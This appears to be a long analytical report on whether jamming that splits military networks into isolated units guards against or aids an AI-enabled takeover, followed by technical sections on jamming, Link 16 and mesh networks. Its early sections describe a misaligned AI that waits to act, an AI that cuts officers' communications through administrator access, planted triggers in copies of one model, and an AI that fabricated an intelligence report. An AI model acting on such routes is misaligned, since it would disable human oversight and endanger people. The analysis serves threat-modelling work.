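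Rival forces also have drawbacks. According to Hamilton College, where De Bruin announced the article, counterbalancing is associated with fewer successful coups, but not with fewer attempts. In a summary of her later book, in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she adds that it can breed resentment that provokes new attempts, and that attempts against a counterbalanced army are more likely to turn into civil war. After doing separate research on counterbalancing, a reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was unimpressed by it as a way to prevent coups. Similarly, in the ten-unit calculation, division lowers the chance that one actor wins everything but raises the chance of violence between the parts.

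The comparison with coups applies to soldiers but not to machines. Soldiers try to guess which side will win and worry about their careers, and their hesitation causes many coups to fail. A fully automated force would lack that hesitation. A drone carries out an order that its software accepts as valid, so a usurper with the right credentials wouldn't need to bluff or make convincing promises.

The islands that jamming creates also differ from the rival forces De Bruin studied. A presidential guard has its own commander, budget and loyalties years before any coup. The two halves of a jammed brigade shared a commander until the link failed, and they expect to be back under that commander when it returns. The deliberate divisions that Forethought recommends would be closer to De Bruin's rival forces.

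### Machines that nobody can watch or stop

A broken network also cuts the weapons off from the people who are supposed to supervise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as an AI model departing from its authorised limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. A cut link removes the operator's ability to constrain the weapon even while the AI is still within its limits. If the AI then exceeds them, the operator may not find out until afterwards.

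Kempkey and colleagues divide this difficulty into noticing that something is going wrong (observability), working out which system is causing it (attribution), and then acting (intervention). They blame hasty deployment and unpredictable interactions between many AI and human agents. Jamming would make all three steps harder. If several cut-off groups of drones are operating in one area, headquarters may learn that a village has been hit without knowing which group did it, whether the drones malfunctioned, or whether an enemy had tampered with them. However, Kempkey and colleagues note that AI monitoring and open-source intelligence might make such failures easier to see.

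*The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) summarises a CNN report about a 2026 incident in which an AI-assisted intelligence report placed nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship bound for Iran. The AI had made this up. American aircraft were apparently already in the air, preparing to attack, when human intelligence caught the mistake. Such a correction helps only if a working link carries it to the people or machines about to act on the error. An uncrewed aircraft out of contact might have carried on with the attack.

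The incident was a near miss and involved no attempt to seize anything. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to look at this real one. A strike on a Chinese ship could have started a war between nuclear powers without anyone taking over the US military, so the takeover risk can't be the only measure of whether a split force is safer.

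A machine cut off from its network also acts on decisions that people made earlier. An article from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, people exercise authority more through design, programming and authorisation, and less at the moment of action. Responsibility then becomes harder to assign. Someone who had altered those earlier instructions would not need a radio link during the battle, and the loss of the link would even help them, because the rightful commander couldn't step in.

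### Permissions that outlast the jamming

Jamming gives an army a good reason to let weapons act alone. A drone that turns back whenever it loses contact is useless near an enemy jammer, so commanders will want software that lets it continue. The army might then let drones act alone permanently, even after the links recover, because they react faster that way or because it has already reassigned their human supervisors.

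Kempkey and colleagues describe a similar process in war more generally. Time pressure favours quick deployment over safety, and a state worn down by long fighting may use AI to fill gaps in its intelligence and administrative staff. Some early decisions to deploy are hard to undo. All of this applies only if the warring parties have AI capable enough to be dangerous. The extra access could have a much smaller effect, or even the opposite one, if the AI assists human decision-makers without replacing them and they still oversee it effectively.

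Legislation could help keep fully autonomous attack from becoming routine. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals to the US Congress, would keep semi-autonomous operation as the default and treat fully autonomous attack as an exception tailored to a particular mission. The exception would expire with the mission, but this limit would be hard to enforce in a long war, when one jammed mission follows another and the exception is in force nearly all the time. The proposals would also make developers document a system's known failures and appropriate uses before the government awards a contract, on the grounds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

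More autonomy for frontline systems doesn't automatically help a usurper, though. Headquarters has less control over a drone that can act without it, and a force full of such drones could be harder to direct as a whole. How a drone would act on its own depends on its instructions, who can change them, and whether thousands of other drones have the same ones.

### A takeover need not wait for a war

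The greatest weakness of the protective case is that it relies on an enemy to do the jamming. An enemy jams where it is fighting and for as long as that is useful to it. Metrick and Watling both expect breaks in the network to be local even in wartime. In peacetime there is no such jamming. A takeover might come then, and in the capital, where headquarters and garrisons can communicate by cable.

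A usurper can also choose when to act. Rebels usually avoid isolated risings that are sure to fail and wait until they have a real chance of winning. A misaligned AI capable of planning a takeover could likewise behave well through a war and act after the links came back. Intermittent jamming would therefore protect less against such an AI than against one that couldn't wait.

Even during a war, jamming might disconnect the wrong units. Suppose it cuts off 30% of a force at the front and leaves the other 70% in contact with headquarters. The usurper loses some weapons, but so do the people who might resist, and the isolated units may have the most human soldiers and the most experience. Those units would also be busy fighting the enemy.

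The best reply is that armies prepare for jamming long before it happens, and the preparations last. A brigade that has trained to fight without headquarters keeps its local supplies, its own maps and the habit of making decisions. Its officers could use these against a usurper even when every radio was working. Much of the protection would therefore come from preparing for jamming, even if no one ever jammed the force. But the preparations protect only to the extent that they strengthen human units. An army that prepares by replacing crews with autonomous machines will still have those machines in peacetime.

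### When the defenders or the AI cut the links

A government that discovered a takeover in progress could break its own network by disconnecting its headquarters, shutting down relays or ordering units to ignore messages until further notice. It could then choose where and when the break happened. But it would have to notice the takeover in time and have a way of cutting the links that was outside the usurper's control. It would also lose the use of those links for organising a response.

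An AI could do the same to people. If it couldn't take over crewed tanks and helicopters, it might instead keep their crews from talking to one another. It might then not need to disable the equipment, which Steckler says AI agents couldn't have done at his old company. A helicopter company might still be able to fly but not know who has seized what, which orders are genuine or whether any other unit is resisting. It would then be in the same position as Singh's hesitating officers.

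Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports on documents that show the US military trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries. An agent that can break into a foreign army's network may have many of the skills needed to break its own army's network. It could also start more easily if its operators had already given it access to friendly systems.

How well this would work depends on how the AI cut the links. Radio jamming needs transmitters, which people can find and destroy, and it may also cut off the AI's own machines. Tampering from inside the network could be more selective. An AI with administrator access might block officers' accounts and leave its own traffic alone, or disable equipment through a faulty update, which is how Smith and Atwell think the Viasat hack worked. The officers would then be cut off from each other while the AI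 could still communicate. Units with independent radios, couriers or prearranged plans would have some defence, and the variety of old military equipment that Steckler describes would help them.

If the AI did have to jam everything, it would depend on machines that could operate without contact with it. It would have trouble communicating with them, as usurpers usually do with their forces, unless it had given them instructions beforehand or they could predict one another's behaviour.

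### Where the two cases part

The most important disagreement is over who makes decisions on an island. If soldiers decide, a break leaves the usurper with many separate groups to persuade, deceive or defeat, and each can refuse. If software decides, the outcome depends on its earlier instructions and on whether anybody has tampered with them. Most islands will have both, perhaps a platoon with a few dozen drones. It will then matter whether the soldiers can switch off the drones without help from headquarters.

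One short text over a poor link may be enough to start a plan that is already in place. A usurper needs to reach only a decisive share of the force's weapons, while a commander who wants to call off an attack may need to reach every weapon in it. Reaching 70% of a force could therefore be enough for a takeover but far too little for a recall.

The calculation with ten units also assumed that the attacker would have to deal with each unit separately, which may not be true if the units run copies of one AI model. If a hidden fault or a planted trigger makes all the copies change sides on a certain date, ten islands offer no more protection than one. If the copies only make the same mistakes, many accidents could happen at once without anyone gaining control. If different surroundings and recent experience make the copies behave differently, the attacker would still have to deal with each island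 separately.

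## How jamming defeats a radio link and how anti-jam data links resist it

A jammer blocks a radio link when its noise is strong enough relative to the wanted signal at the receiving antenna. A short formula gives the ratio of noise to signal and shows why one jammer can cut some links while others nearby keep working.

### The contest at the receiving antenna

Suppose a sender transmits with power P_S through an antenna of gain G_S. Gain measures how strongly an antenna favours a particular direction, compared with one that radiates equally in all directions. In free space, with no ground, hills or buildings in the way, the power spreads over a sphere whose area is 4πd_S² at distance d_S. Doubling the distance therefore leaves a quarter as much power on each square metre. The receiving antenna collects an amount that depends on its own gain towards the sender, G_RS, and on the wavelength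 λ:

S = P_S G_S G_RS λ² / (4πd_S)²

The same reasoning applies to a jammer with power P_J and antenna gain G_J at distance d_J, if the receiving antenna has gain G_RJ in the jammer's direction:

J = P_J G_J G_RJ λ² / (4πd_J)²

When both use the same frequency, dividing J by S cancels the wavelength and the constants:

J/S = [(P_J G_J) / (P_S G_S)] × (d_S / d_J)² × (G_RJ / G_RS)

An engineering reference page, RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required*, gives the same formula with an extra term for losses. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* lecture slides invert the ratio and omit the last factor. Omitting it is correct if the receiving antenna picks up both transmitters equally well.

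If a 1 W sender is 5 km from a receiver and a 100 W jammer is 2 km from it, all with antennas that favour no direction, the jamming arrives 625 times as strong as the signal. The jammer's greater power accounts for a factor of 100, and its shorter distance for a factor of (5/2)², or 6.25. Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB means a factor of ten. Multiplying factors means adding their decibels, so the ratio here is 20 + 8 = 28 dB.

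Both distances in the formula are measured to the receiver, so a link can fail in one direction and work in the other. Suppose two units 5 km apart both transmit at 1 W, and the jammer is 2 km beyond the forward unit. The forward unit faces the full 28 dB, while the rear unit, 7 km from the jammer, faces only about 17 dB. Radios that could tolerate 20 dB would carry the forward unit's reports to the rear but no orders back.

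Between two radios near the ground, received power often falls with roughly the fourth power of distance, rather than the square as in free space, because reflections partly cancel the direct signal. A jammer on a drone or a hilltop may have a clear path to the receiver while the wanted signal fades among trees. But a ridge between the jammer and the receiver can block enough of the jamming to preserve a link that would fail according to the formula.

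### Processing gain and jamming margin

An ordinary radio link would not survive 28 dB of jamming because it needs its signal to be stronger than the noise. A link can tolerate more jamming if the sender spreads the signal over far more bandwidth than the message requires, which lets the receiver recombine the signal and reject most of the noise. The resulting advantage, called processing gain, is the spread bandwidth divided by the data rate. If a stream of 10,000 bits per second occupies 1 MHz, the processing gain is 100, or 20 dB. *An Introduction to Spread-Spectrum Communications*, published by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives typical values of 10 to 60 dB. A gain of 60 dB would limit the same 1 MHz to one bit per second.

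The jamming margin is the highest jamming-to-signal ratio at which the link still works. According to the textbook *EW 102*, it equals the processing gain minus system losses and minus the signal-to-noise ratio that the receiver needs at its output. If the receiver needs 10 dB and the losses are negligible, 20 dB of processing gain leaves a margin of 10 dB. The jamming-to-signal ratio in the example is 28 dB, which is 18 dB above the margin, so the link fails.

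The two units could restore the link by moving to within about 0.63 km of each other, where the ratio falls to 10 dB and the link just holds. They could also stay 5 km apart and give the receiver an antenna that suppresses the jammer by 20 dB, which brings the ratio down to 8 dB.

With these radios, the link fails if the jammer's distance from the receiver is less than about 3.2 times the sender's. A jammer 15 km away can cut a 5 km link, but it must come within about 1.6 km to cut a 500 m link, which is one reason to relay messages over several short hops. These distances grow with more powerful equipment. In the Air Force Academy's example, a 1 kW radio with an antenna gain of 3 sends aircraft positions to a missile site 80 km away, and an enemy aircraft jams the site with 2 kW through an antenna with a gain of 20. The receiver works as long as the signal is at least 6% as strong as the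 jamming, so the aircraft has to come within about 72 km of the site to cut the link.

### What each defence costs

Frequency hopping switches the signal between channels many times a second, in an order that the sender and receiver both generate from a secret key. A jammer without the key can put all its power on one channel and disrupt an occasional hop, or cover every channel weakly. If it spreads 100 W evenly over 51 channels, each gets about 2 W, which is 17 dB less than if it put all its power on one. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that the set of usable channels is limited, so a jammer improves its chances by covering many of them at once. Hopping therefore needs a wide band of frequencies, which other users also want. It also needs the sender's and receiver's clocks to stay closely aligned.

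Direct-sequence spreading replaces each bit with a rapid series of pulses called chips. The sender multiplies the message by a random-looking code, and the receiver multiplies what arrives by the same code. This restores the message but spreads the jammer's power over a wide band, and the receiver then filters out most of that power. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Spread-Spectrum Playground* gives the gain as 10 log₁₀(chips per bit), so 100 chips per bit provide 20 dB. The Academy's companion text, *EP for Communications*, considers 30 dB of gain against a jammer 20 dB stronger than the signal and calls the remaining 10 dB comfortable. But a receiver that needs 10 dB, like the one in the earlier example, would have no margin.

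*A Game-Theoretic Approach* adds that direct-sequence spreading takes complex design and a lot of energy, which limits its use in small battery-powered sensors. It also states that an attacker without the code cannot jam the channel, but this is an overstatement, since the 100 W jammer in the example overcomes 20 dB of spreading through power alone. Spreading works best against narrowband jamming, according to the survey *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021). Several radios with different codes can share a band because each one's signal looks like faint noise to the rest, but *NCW 101* (2010), a primer on networked warfare, explains that jam resistance falls in proportion to the number of radios.

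Error-correcting codes add redundant bits that let the receiver rebuild damaged parts of a message. They are especially useful against pulsed jamming, in which a jammer with a fixed average power transmits for, for example, a tenth of the time at ten times the power, destroying a run of bits. *Advanced coding schemes against jamming in telecommand links* (2013) describes how interleaving limits the damage. The sender shuffles the bits of many code blocks before transmission, so when the receiver puts them back in order, the burst has left a few errors in each block instead of wiping out one block. The redundant bits take up capacity, and the receiver has to wait for the whole shuffled batch before decoding any of it.

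An antenna with several elements can also create a null, a direction in which it receives almost nothing. The receiver adjusts the timing and strength of each element's output so that the jammer's signal cancels out when the outputs are combined, while the sender's signal remains. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies* describes this for a mobile-phone base station, which estimates the wanted user's channel even while a jammer is transmitting and designs a filter to remove the jamming. The equipment costs more and takes up space, and an antenna with a few elements can cancel only a few jammers at once. A null doesn't help if the jammer is in nearly the same direction as the sender, because the antenna would suppress both.

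Narrow beams concentrate power on the intended partner. JED's *jamming efficacy of communications links* (2022) explains that a directional antenna strengthens the signals a radio transmits and improves the signal-to-noise ratio of those it receives. But the antenna has to point at its partner, which is difficult between two vehicles on rough ground, and it can't easily serve twenty partners in different directions.

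### Inside Link 16

Link 16, the tactical data link that NATO aircraft, ships and ground units use, combines several of these defences. It is a standardised military radio system for sharing tracks, orders and status messages. Each message has a fixed format. One type reports an aircraft's position, another assigns a mission and another directs a weapon in flight.

The radios take turns transmitting. *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, a guidebook for Link 16 users, explains that the system divides every second into 128 time slots and that planners assign each terminal slots for transmitting and receiving before the operation. The most common settings let a terminal send a given kind of report every 3, 6 or 12 seconds. A slot starts with a variable delay, called jitter, which makes it harder to predict when the transmission will begin. The terminal then sends pulses that help the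 receiver synchronise, followed by the message. The slot ends with a quiet period that gives the signal time to reach distant units before the next slot opens.

Within a time slot, a Link 16 terminal sends a pulse of 6.4 microseconds, pauses for 6.6 microseconds and moves to another frequency. That makes about 77,000 hops a second. SINCGARS, an American combat radio, hops 111 times a second, according to Air Force Academy slides. Link 16 uses 51 frequencies between 969 and 1,206 MHz, with gaps where aircraft identification systems operate. In its more robust mode, it sends each symbol twice, on two independently chosen frequencies, so a jammer that spoils one copy may miss the other.

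Encryption protects both the message and its transmission. One key, or one setting of a key, encrypts the message's contents. Another controls the transmission's hopping pattern, jitter and artificial noise. An enemy without the keys therefore cannot read the message and also has trouble predicting when the next pulse will come and on what frequency.

*Performance Analysis of a Link-16/JTIDS Compatible Waveform Transmitted Over a Channel* (Lekkakos, 2008) describes the remaining layers. Each symbol carries five bits and is sent as 32 chips. A Reed-Solomon code, a common type of error-correcting code, turns every 15 symbols into 31. It can repair up to eight wrong symbols, or 16 missing ones if the receiver knows which they are. Lekkakos calculated that a different pulse design compatible with the same channel would tolerate roughly twice as much pulsed jamming.

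Link 16's processing gain is roughly 25 dB before error correction, with 8 dB from the chips and 17 dB from the 51 frequencies. Suppose two aircraft are 100 km apart and transmit at 200 W, and a 10 kW ground jammer with an antenna gain of 100 is 200 km from the receiving aircraft. The jamming arrives 1,250 times as strong as the signal, or 31 dB, which exceeds the processing gain, so the link fails. The Department of War's *Link 16 Electromagnetic Compatibility Features Certification Manual* (2026) also sets limits for a 1,000 W mode, which would lower the ratio to 24 dB, but that might still be too much. Link 16 would easily survive a 100 W jammer at the same distance.

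The manual also describes how peacetime rules constrain the link. Link 16 shares its band with civil air navigation, so a terminal must be able to avoid some frequencies and operate on as few as 37. A jammer then has fewer frequencies to cover, and the link loses about 1.4 dB. In the normal protective mode, terminals also count their own pulses and stop transmitting if they exceed a limit within 12 seconds. Combat mode relaxes the automatic shutdowns, so a force that trains under the stricter settings may have a network that behaves differently in war.

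All this depends on the terminals keeping the same time. One terminal serves as the time reference and regularly sends a message that lets others find the network. A new terminal uses that message to roughly set its clock, then exchanges timing signals to correct the remaining error. According to the guidebook, if the reference disappears, terminals whose clocks have warmed up can continue for hours, though their timing gets worse. The others can therefore keep communicating after losing any single unit, but starting a network or joining one late is harder without the reference.

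### Links that use narrow beams

Link 16 normally transmits in all directions, so an enemy can detect it from any side. Early versions of the F-22 stealth fighter could receive Link 16 but not transmit on it, because transmitting would have revealed the aircraft. Stealth aircraft instead use directional links among themselves. The F-35's link sends narrow beams from one aircraft to the next, and a jammer outside the beam has to overcome the extra signal strength and the receiving antenna's weak response in the jammer's direction. However, these links reach few partners. The F-22 has a different directional link, and the two types of aircraft need a gateway to exchange data over these links, so efforts to avoid detection and resist jamming have already caused a small split in the network.

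Protected military satellites extend similar defences over thousands of kilometres. The American AEHF satellites hop over a wide band at extremely high frequencies and can form nulls towards jammers on the ground. Their data rates range from 75 bits per second to about 8 million. A signal hopped over the full 2 GHz uplink band would have a processing gain of about 74 dB at the lowest rate but only 24 dB at the highest. The system is expensive and relies on a handful of large satellites. Commercial satellites are cheaper and more plentiful, but Logan and Heck (2026), in *Beyond SATCOM*, an article from the Army's centre for lessons learned, list jamming, spoofing and cyber intrusion among their weaknesses and warn against relying on them too heavily.

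Optical links send data by laser, so radio noise has no effect on them. A beam that spreads by a tenth of a milliradian is only about 10 metres wide after 100 km, which gives an enemy little chance of intercepting it from the side. An enemy could try to dazzle the receiver with another laser, but only from within the receiver's narrow field of view. Optical links work very well between satellites, which are above the weather. Near the ground, fog, smoke, thick cloud or a tree can block the beam, and both ends must point with great precision. In Watling's design for a brigade, the drone that relays the laser message would have to stay within sight of both the vehicle and the headquarters.

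### How jammers respond

A jammer can try to follow the hops by listening for the signal, identifying its frequency and transmitting there. *Achieving Hiding and Smart Anti-Jamming Communication* (2025) models a moving jammer that does this whenever the signal it receives exceeds a threshold, and otherwise sweeps across the band or jams many frequencies at once. Following works only if the noise reaches the receiver before the sender changes frequency. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. A Link 16 pulse lasts 6.4 microseconds, so the route from sender to jammer to receiver can be at most 1.9 km longer than the direct route, even if the jammer reacts instantly. SINCGARS stays on a frequency for about nine milliseconds, in which radio waves travel 2,700 km, so the extra distance hardly matters and a jammer has time to react.

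In the same paper, an AI agent chooses the sender's frequency and amount of spreading, partly to keep the signal below the jammer's threshold. The receiver sends these choices to the sender over a control link. A real jammer could attack that link too, and the sender and receiver would then need settings they had agreed on in advance.

Jamming synchronisation can take less effort than jamming every message. A terminal that has just restarted cannot join Link 16 until it receives the entry message and aligns its clock, so a jammer that blocks those steps keeps it out of the network. Terminals already in the network are much less vulnerable to this because they can run for hours on their own clocks.

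Jammers can also disrupt a network's timing by interfering with satellite navigation. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026), by an executive at the radio manufacturer Cubic Defense, reports that such interference degrades network timing, navigation and artillery fire control. The satellite signal is easy to jam because it comes from about 20,000 km away. If a satellite transmits the equivalent of 500 W towards the Earth, the signal from a 1 W jammer 10 km from the receiver arrives about 8,000 times as strong (39 dB). Networks that take their time from one of their own terminals avoid this dependence on satellites. Link 16 usually works that way, though it can also use satellite time.

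A sender could try to overcome the jamming by transmitting at higher power, but this makes the sender easier to find. In the original example, the sender would need 62.5 W instead of 1 W to restore the link, and an enemy receiver could then detect it from nearly eight times as far away in free space. Spreading makes the signal harder to detect by lowering the power at any one frequency, and a narrow beam hides it from most directions. Link 16 terminals can keep synchronised by listening alone, so an aircraft that stops transmitting to avoid detection remains in the network. The jammer has to transmit at high power, and weapons can home in on its signal.

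According to an article from Cubic Defense, jammed units often switch to less secure links, which may make them easier to detect. An enemy who wants to read or fake messages may therefore jam the secure link and leave the less secure one open.

### Which traffic gets through

Lowering the data rate is often the easiest way to survive jamming, because it raises processing gain without extra power or bandwidth. The link in the example, which failed by 18 dB at 10,000 bits per second, would just work at 160 bits per second in the same 1 MHz. At that rate, a 70-bit message with a target's coordinates would take less than half a second to send, and a 160-character text about eight seconds. A modest video stream of 1 million bits per second would need 6.25 GHz of bandwidth for the same protection, more than any ordinary tactical radio has.

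Link 16 shows the same limits in a real system. A slot in the robust mode carries 210 bits of message data, so all the users of one net share about 27,000 bits per second. A one-megabyte photograph would occupy the whole net for about five minutes. The longest standard message contains 560 bits and fits in three slots. Lekkakos describes an upgrade that raises the data rate up to tenfold but reduces robustness and range. He considers its fastest mode probably too fragile for most combat.

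Voice needs more data than text and less than video, but on Link 16 it is also less well protected than encoded data. According to the guidebook, voice remains understandable with up to 10% of the bits wrong, compared with 50% for encoded data. The 50% figure makes sense if about half the symbols are missing and the receiver knows which ones, since the code can fill in 16 out of 31. It can't refer to random errors, because a receiver that guessed every bit would also get half of them wrong. A pilot may therefore lose the controller's voice and still receive target data on the screen.

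Repetition also favours short messages. A low-flying cruise missile may leave defenders 60 to 90 seconds between detection and interception, according to the Cubic Defense article. A radar that reports the missile's position every 12 seconds would send at least five updates in that time. If jamming destroyed half of them, the defenders would have a rougher track but might still fire. Losing half the packets of a compressed video could make the picture useless, because each frame depends on earlier ones.

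Logan and Heck would make ordinary tactical radios the fallback when satellite links fail, and they want commanders to practise with periods of radio-only communication. A unit that switches to these radios can still report its position or receive an order, but it may lose live video and access to a large AI model in the cloud.

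## When a battlefield mesh network splits into islands

A mesh network can often get round a jammed link by relaying messages through other radios. It breaks into islands if too many links fail, but it can become too slow to be useful well before that.

### How the radios find and repair routes

Radios form a mesh by broadcasting short hello messages that list the neighbours whose signals they receive. If a radio's own address appears in a neighbour's list, the link between them works both ways. Radios check this because jamming can cut a link in only one direction. The lists also identify the radios two hops away, where a hop is one transmission from radio to radio.

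Proactive routing works out every route in advance. *The Optimized Link State Routing Protocol Version 2* (Clausen, Dearlove and colleagues, 2014) sets out an internet standard for this, OLSRv2. Radios announce their links to the whole network, and the announcements would clog the channel if every radio repeated every one. Each radio therefore picks a few neighbours as multipoint relays, enough to reach everyone two hops away, and only these repeat its announcements. If three of a radio's twelve neighbours can reach all the radios two hops away, the other nine don't need to repeat its announcements. Each radio then calculates its own table of shortest routes, without a central controller.

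In on-demand routing, a radio looks for a route only when it has a message to send. *Ad hoc On-Demand Distance Vector (AODV) Routing* (Perkins, Belding-Royer and Das, 2003) describes the steps. Suppose a platoon wants to reach an artillery battery three hops away. Its radio broadcasts a route request, and each radio that passes the request on records where it came from. When the request reaches the battery, or a radio with a recent route to it, a reply returns along the recorded path and sets up the route. Sequence numbers show which routes are newer, so that traffic doesn't circle along outdated ones. If a relay drops out, the radio before it sends an error message to the neighbours that depend on the route. They stop using it, and the platoon's radio can send a new request.

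OLSRv2 keeps routes ready, but its announcements use airtime even when nobody has anything to send. AODV uses less airtime on idle routes, but the first message has to wait while the protocol finds a route. Jamming that makes links repeatedly drop and return hurts both, because OLSRv2's tables go out of date and AODV has to keep searching. AODV is also designed for networks in which every radio can be trusted. An enemy with a captured radio and its keys could advertise a fresh route to headquarters and then discard the messages that arrive.

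### Why a large mesh slows down

Every relayed message takes airtime from other radios. Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, calculated how much this costs. They placed n radios at random in a fixed area, let each transmit W bits per second on a shared channel and gave each a random destination. The throughput per radio, apart from a constant factor, is

λ = W / √(n log n)

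The limit comes from a tradeoff in transmission range. If the range is r and the average distance to a destination is L, a message needs about L/r hops, so the network has to carry about nλL/r bits per second. A longer range reduces the number of hops, but each transmission blocks other radios over an area proportional to r², so only about 1/r² transmissions can happen at once. Setting nλL/r equal to W/r² gives λ = W/(nLr), so shortening the range raises the rate λ. But if r falls below about √(log n / πn), some radios lose contact altogether. Substituting that minimum range for r gives the limit.

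By this formula, a mesh that grows from 20 radios to 200 leaves each user with about 24% of the earlier throughput. Even this is optimistic, since Gupta and Kumar assumed stationary radios and a perfect schedule without collisions. Adding relays helps little, since a network with 100 users would need about 4,500 extra relay radios to give each user five times the throughput. If all the traffic goes to one headquarters, throughput is even lower, because 200 radios then share one receiver's capacity.

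Later work loosened the limit. Franceschetti, Dousse and colleagues showed in *On the throughput capacity of random wireless networks* that randomly placed radios can achieve 1/√n, which is slightly better. Ozgur, Leveque and Tse (2007) went further with a scheme in which groups of radios cooperate like one large antenna. Total throughput can then grow in proportion to the number of radios, as TU Berlin's *Capacity Scaling Laws for Large Networks* explains. But the radios in each group would have to coordinate closely, which would be hard for moving vehicles under jamming.

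The limit applies to traffic that crosses the network. Radios that send data only to their neighbours can keep a steady data rate however large the mesh grows, so a platoon's mesh may work well while a flat mesh for a whole division becomes congested even without jamming.

### Clusters and their gateways

One remedy is to divide the mesh into clusters and send outside traffic through a gateway in each. With 200 radios in ten clusters of 20, most messages stay local and only the ten gateways handle long-distance traffic. Mobile phone networks are similar, with cables connecting the base stations. Gupta and Kumar warn that base stations joined by ordinary radio face the same capacity limit, so gateways work best when linked by cable, laser or satellite.

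A cluster with one gateway becomes an island if that gateway fails. The gateway is also easy to find, because it transmits more than its neighbours. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) describes how the opposing force at the exercise Ivy Mass dealt with this by moving the radios that transmitted most often as far as it could from the 4th Infantry Division's sensors. A second gateway gives a cluster some protection, as long as the same jammer can't reach both.

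All traffic between the cluster and headquarters passes through the gateway, so someone who takes over the gateway can hold back all that traffic, even if encryption prevents them from reading it.

### The threshold at which a mesh breaks up

When radios are scattered at random over a wide plain, each able to reach any other within a fixed range, they form many small groups if they have fewer than about 4.5 neighbours on average. With more than that, one group extends across the whole plain. Mathematicians have no exact value for this threshold. *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest* (2012), a paper about flying between randomly placed obstacles, reports a simulation estimate of between 4.508 and 4.515, with 99.99% confidence.

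A connected group that spans the network can still leave out a few radios. According to *Bootstrap Percolation on Random Geometric Graphs* (2012), connecting all n radios in a network takes an average of about ln n neighbours per radio, or 5.3 for 200 radios. At that density, one of the 200 would typically still have no neighbours.

Suppose a mesh has 200 radios with an average of 12 neighbours each, comfortably above both figures. Jamming then removes 6 dB of margin from every link, margin being the amount by which the signal exceeds what the receiver needs. Six dB is a factor of four in power, so in free space the range halves. A circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area, so the average falls from 12 neighbours to 3. The mesh breaks into islands, and about ten radios have no neighbours at all, although all 200 still work.

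The change is abrupt, although less so with only 200 radios than in an infinitely large network. A loss of 4 dB would have left 4.8 neighbours, just above the threshold, and 5 dB would have left 3.8, below it. A commander who sees the mesh working well under moderate jamming may therefore have little warning before it breaks up.

Spreading out has the same effect as jamming. If the units double the distance between them, each radio again has 3 neighbours instead of 12. Lt. Col. John Brasher, who led the opposing force at Ivy Mass, told Breaking Defense that units should be "uncomfortably dispersed" to avoid detection. That is sensible advice against artillery and drones, but following it removes the spare neighbours that would have kept a mesh connected.

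Real terrain can make the mesh harder or easier to split. Near the ground, where power often falls with the fourth power of distance, a 6 dB loss shortens the range by only 29% and leaves each radio with six neighbours. The mesh splits only when the loss reaches about 8.5 dB. But hills and woods remove links unevenly. *How an experiment in New Jersey could shape the Army's future network* (Albon, 2024) reports that rolling hills and thick tree lines easily block connections at one Army test site.

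Roads are especially bad for a mesh because messages have no way around a gap. If 200 vehicles are spaced at random along a road, again with 12 neighbours each, the column has 0.5 breaks on average. Halving the radio range still leaves each vehicle with six neighbours, but it raises the average to about ten breaks.

A relay drone can connect islands that have no direct path between them. In www1.ru's *Mesh Network Vulnerability for "Geran" Drones Revealed After Starlink Shutdown* (2026), the Russian military observer Vlad Shlepchenko explains that mesh modems work better in the air than on the ground because no buildings or ruins block the signal. But a relay high enough to have a line of sight to all the islands is also in the line of sight of more jammers, and it becomes a gateway that the enemy can shoot down.

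In the example with 12 neighbours, an enemy destroying radios at random would have to remove about 62% of them to bring the average below 4.5 neighbours. An enemy who can identify the gateways needs to destroy far fewer radios to split the mesh. *Percolation Processes and Wireless Network Resilience to Degree-Dependent and Cascading Node Failures* (2009) extends the mathematics to failures that depend on how many neighbours a node has, and to cascades. A cascade might begin when traffic from a lost gateway overloads the next one.

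Jamming also affects a mesh unevenly. One jammer makes a hole that traffic can go around unless the hole reaches from one edge of the mesh to the other. Several jammers can overlap, and the U.S. Army team that simulated outages at Ivy Mass pointed out that knocking out the nearest one leaves the rest jamming at lower intensity.

### What happens to information inside an island

Once the mesh has split, each island has its own picture of the battle. Chan, Santry and Hawkins, in *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, give the example of a platoon leader who reports a position every minute over an unreliable radio. When reports stop arriving, the commander's map goes out of date. The platoon can switch to the next radio on a prearranged list or report to another unit with a better link. Software can also estimate where the platoon has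 gone, but someone could mistake the estimate on the map for a report.

Shared records raise a harder problem. Suppose two islands hold copies of a list showing three remaining missiles. If both can assign missiles immediately, the list stays available, but they may assign more than three between them. If neither can assign one until the copies agree, the list stays consistent, but nobody can fire. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between consistency and availability, and no software can avoid it while the link is down. Commanders can soften it by deciding beforehand that one island may use two missiles and the other one.

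When the islands reconnect, the software has to merge their records. It can keep the latest report of a friendly unit's position. Enemy sightings are harder to merge, because two islands may have recorded the same tank under different numbers, and the merged map would show two tanks. Ammunition counts have to reflect what both islands fired. Merging records can't undo actions the islands have already taken, such as each sending its only bridging team to a different river.

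Chan and colleagues stress the importance of timestamps, because updates applied in the wrong order can make a unit appear to move in the wrong direction. If two islands' clocks have drifted two minutes apart, an old position may replace a new one. They also recommend sending the most important data first in case the link fails again, and expect people will have to check some critical records by hand.

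AI models have a similar problem because training one takes large amounts of raw data, which a poor link can't carry. Chan and colleagues see two options: moving the data to central computers or putting enough computing power near the front to train locally. With central training, an island's model may become outdated during a long break in the connection, while local training could leave islands with different models.

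### Carrying messages across the gaps

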